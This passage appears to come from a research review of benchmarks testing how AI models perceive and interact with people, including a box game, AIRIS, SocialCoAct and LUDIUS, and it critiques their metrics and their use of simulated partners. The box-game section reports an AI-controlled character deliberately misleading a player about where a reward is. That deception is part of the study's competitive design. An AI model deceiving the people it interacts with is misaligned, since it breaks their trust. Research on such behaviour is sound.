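Good cooperation also requires a machine to make its own intentions clear. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested both sides of this exchange with a game in a simulated room. One of two boxes contains a reward, and only a character called Marie knows which. For ten rounds, she and another player take turns moving, rotating and showing facial expressions. The other player can also ask her a question in three of the rounds. At the end, the box closest to the other player opens.

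In cooperative games, Marie should help the player find the reward. In competitive games, she should stop him, but her expected behaviour depends on how much she thinks about his beliefs. If she considers only her own wish for the reward, she is expected to walk towards it, which reveals its location. If she also considers what the player will infer from her behaviour, she is expected to lead him to the empty box. A model's score is the share of the 50 games in each condition that end as expected.

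The researchers tested 11 vision-language models, one text-only model and PCM-LLM, a structured system they had developed earlier. None of the vision-language models scored significantly above 50 per cent in any condition.

One bottleneck was sending signals. Three models hardly moved, so most of their games ended without either box opening. Most of the others moved and looked around in ways that had little to do with where the reward was. InternVL3.5-14B was an exception. In cooperative games, its Marie usually moved and looked towards the correct box.

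But the player's final choice was still unrelated to her signals, which suggests a second problem in interpreting and acting on them. Poor visual perception can't fully explain this, because the game also gives the models the characters' positions and orientations as text. In one game with Qwen3-VL-8B, Marie told the player that the treasure was in the light box, but his recorded preferences didn't change and his only step was towards the dark box.

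To test whether the models needed the pictures, Yan and colleagues gave two of them blank images. This had no consistent effect on the outcomes. MiniCPM-V 4.5's signals also stayed much the same, but InternVL3.5-8B's became clearer. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well Marie's movements pointed to the reward, its score rose from 0.04 to 0.56 in one of the cooperative conditions. The researchers suggest that the pictures had been distracting it. But the text still gave everyone's position, so the models lost little that they needed when the pictures were blank. The test shows that these two models could play without the pictures, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they could use visual signals if they had to.

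PCM-LLM keeps an explicit record of what each character believes and wants, and plans several moves ahead, while a language model handles the conversation. It produced the expected outcome in 90 and 84 per cent of the two kinds of cooperative game, and in 92 and 70 per cent of the two kinds of competitive game. In one game, Marie, a character it controlled, walked up to the box with the treasure but looked displeased and said she preferred the other box, and the player then chose the empty one.

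PCM-LLM's success shows that the game is playable, and that explicitly linking beliefs to actions is enough to play it well. It doesn't show that vision-language models need the same structure. The researchers designed PCM-LLM for this kind of social reasoning, whereas the vision-language models had to interpret instructions such as "Your strategy complexity should match your theory of mind order." They had at most 14 billion parameters, and a larger model might interpret such instructions better. There is also no human baseline.

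Two InternVL models got worse results in cooperative games after being trained to copy PCM-LLM's individual moves, and the players still didn't follow Marie's signals.

### Following a scene from cue to reaction

ALIVE-World and the box game mix perception with the consequences of a model's earlier actions. AIRIS, a benchmark by Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AIRIS*, avoids this by testing every model on the same 357 first-person clips. The model takes the perspective of the person wearing the camera and answers questions about four stages of the exchange:

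- **Attention:** who is trying to interact with the wearer, and what that person is looking at or pointing to
- **Intention:** what that person wants
- **Reaction:** whether the wearer should respond, and exactly how
- **Interaction:** whether the exchange succeeded and whether anyone behaved inappropriately

Suppose a stallholder looks up at the wearer and reaches under the counter. She might be looking for a bag or for change. A moment later, she holds a bag open, making it clear that she wants the wearer to put the apples in it. For questions about what to do during the exchange, the model sees the clip only up to the moment of the question. If it is asked what she wants before then, the right answer is "insufficient evidence".

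Each stage has 2,000 questions, and Zhou and colleagues tested 45 models. The table shows scores for six of them, on a scale from 0 to 100. A "complete reaction" means the model correctly decided whether to respond, what kind of response to give and which specific action to take, including the purpose of anything it would say.

| | Attention | Intention | Reaction | Interaction | Complete reactions |
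|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.6 | 50.1 | 48.9 | 72.9 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.1 | 49.6 | 62.0 | 76.0 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 72.3 | 48.5 | 65.5 | 73.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.2 | 47.2 | 47.9 | 72.3 | 14.4 |
| RynnBrain-30B | 65.6 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 67.4 | 14.7 |
| HY-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 68.8 | 71.6 | 2.8 |

Noticing cues and choosing reactions are different abilities in these tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31 points higher on attention than HY-Embodied, a model specialised for robots, but 20 points lower on reactions.

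No model got more than 14.7 per cent of the complete reactions right. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models can make some of the separate decisions but can't combine them. However, judging by the scores, a model that never responded to anyone could do almost as well.

The benchmark also reports an F1 score averaged over two answers, responding and not responding. If a model always answers "don't respond", and this is right in a share p of cases, its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) for that answer and zero for the other, so the average is p/(1 + p). Several models have an average F1 of 0.126, which matches such a model if p = 0.144. Their score for complete reactions is also exactly 14.4 per cent, as it would be for such a model, because there is no further action to choose when the right decision is not to respond.

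The ranking by complete reactions is therefore misleading, because it places a model that ignores everyone above HY-Embodied, which got more of the individual decisions right. The low scores still mean that no model was good at both responding fully and holding back when it should. But the requirement is strict, since a nod and a "thank you" may both be good responses to the stallholder. The main results also include no human scores for comparison.

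AIRIS also measures whether models recognise an intention in time to act on it. The score for each exchange is

(T − p) / (T − t) × (1 − g),

where T is when the wearer responds, t is when the first question comes after the intention has become clear, and p is the time from which the model's answers stay correct. The last term, g, is the share of earlier questions for which the model named an intention instead of waiting. Suppose the first question after the intention becomes clear comes at 4 seconds, the model's answers stay correct from 7 seconds, and the wearer responds at 10 seconds. The model gets (10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = 0.5 for timing. If it guessed too early on one of four previous questions, its final score is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The highest average was 0.237, from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

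GPT-5.6 Sol named an intention too early 57 per cent of the time. But this measure also penalises early guesses that are correct, and people often act on such guesses. If Anna glances at a van, Ben may clear a path to it before he is certain where she is going. An early guess is harmful only if acting on it leads to a worse result than waiting. Recorded clips can't test this because the people in them behave the same way whatever the model answers.

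### Choosing gestures and running errands

*SocialCoAct* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 423 multiple-choice questions about first-person recordings of group conversations. Some questions concern the overall activity or a speaker's intention. In the rest, the model is given a spoken reply and must choose which gestures a humanoid robot should make with it, and at which words. Three people picked gestures from a list of 23, and the majority's choice counted as correct.

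Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max had the highest overall accuracy, at 77.54 per cent. Understanding a conversation didn't ensure a good choice of gestures. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 92.13 per cent on the overall activity and 81.05 per cent on speakers' intentions, but 56.90 per cent on gestures. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the hard questions, at 46.51 per cent. Ma and colleagues classed a question as hard if at most one of four other models answered it correctly, which makes low scores likely.

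The gesture questions are also a weak test of perception. Adding pictures to the transcript raised accuracy by 1.26 points for one small model and 8.79 for another, but lowered it by 4.18 for a third. Ma and colleagues then connected a model to a simulated and a physical robot. All ten runs in each setting produced a reply and a gesture, but nobody judged whether the gestures helped a conversation. The median delay was 12.63 seconds in simulation and 7.57 seconds for the physical robot, though the second figure excludes camera transmission, communication with the robot and the movement itself.

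*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether a model is a useful partner. The model controls a simulated household robot that can talk, fetch things and hand them to people, and it is scored on 750 episodes over six simulated weeks. In one episode, a young child asks for a blue cup that she thinks contains juice, but the robot has heard that it contains wine. To pass, the robot has to move the cup away from her, because if it only refused, the cup would still be within her reach.

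The simulator scores most episodes from what the robot did and where objects ended up, and a language model judges the dialogue where necessary. To separate choosing an action from carrying it out, Kim and colleagues also had the language model judge whether the robot attempted a suitable response, whether or not it succeeded. The table shows both results as percentages of all episodes.

| | Attempted a suitable response | Passed |
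|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.3 | 83.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.2 | 82.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 79.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, fine-tuned | 65.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 56.7 | 26.8 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 24.3 |

The weaker models failed many episodes even though they had chosen a suitable response. GPT-4o and the original Qwen3.6-35B often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak, so the residents heard nothing. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-35B on other social scenes raised its pass rate by 26 points but its share of suitable attempts by only 9, so most of the improvement came from carrying out its decisions better.

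The software around the model matters just as much. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46.2 per cent of the episodes in three of the weeks with a minimal set-up. The same model passed 67.0 per cent with better-organised commands, and 79.5 per cent with a memory system and more detailed instructions as well.

The best models from six developers did worst when several people were involved. Their average pass rate was 87.4 per cent for remembering people's preferences and history, but 66.1 per cent for keeping track of what each person knew or believed. LUDIUS can't show how much models would gain from better vision, because it has no separate perception score and makes perception easier by identifying speakers and putting labelled boxes around recognised faces.

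### When the partners and judges are models too

The table shows who the models interacted with and what counted as success.

| Study | Other party | What determined success |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Characters played by models | Purchases and group decisions in the simulator |
| Wan and colleagues | Characters played by models | A vote by three models |
| Yan and colleagues | A player controlled by a model | Which box opened |
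| Zhou and colleagues | People in recordings | Answers that experts had reviewed |
| Ma and colleagues | People in recordings | Answers that people had checked |
| Kim and colleagues | Partly scripted residents played by a model | Simulator records and a model's judgment of dialogue |

Simulated partners let researchers repeat the same situation many times, but they may respond well to behaviour that would annoy a person. In ALIVE-World, four of the tested models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, o3 and GPT-5) also play the other characters. Even among these simulated partners, success depends partly on the partner. When the researchers changed which model played the partners, the rankings correlated at 0.72 in the shop and 0.68 in the discussion.

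Xu and colleagues compared their simulated characters with people. Ten raters watched clips, imagined themselves in a character's place and scored how they would feel about the tested model. Their scores correlated with the character's at 0.72, slightly higher than the average correlation between raters, 0.67. This is good evidence that the characters' feelings are plausible, but the raters weren't shopping or spending their own money, and people who predict that a pushy assistant would put them off may still buy from one.

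Judgments by models vary in reliability too. In AgentViSS, all three judges agreed on only 56 per cent of the adaptation scores, which its main finding is based on. Two of the judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were also tested models. LUDIUS's scoring is more reliable because only 273 of its 750 episodes need a judge, and the judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 90 per cent of a sample of its decisions.

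None of these six studies relates a perception score to success with human partners. The navigation tests by Munje and colleagues provide a small part of the missing evidence, because people's answers about the scene, including advice, helped a model choose the same path as the robot's operator. But agreeing with the operator doesn't show that pedestrians would have found the robot easier to walk around.

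A model that perceives people better may also plan and speak better, so comparing more models won't settle the question by itself. A more informative experiment would keep the model and the robot the same and change only what the model knows about the scene. People could carry boxes with the robot many times, and in a random half of the trials the model would also receive an accurate description of their gaze, posture and movements, without any advice on what to do. If the pairs did better in those trials, poor perception was limiting the robot's performance. If they did no better, the problem would more likely be in how the robot uses what it perceives, or in how quickly and skilfully it acts.
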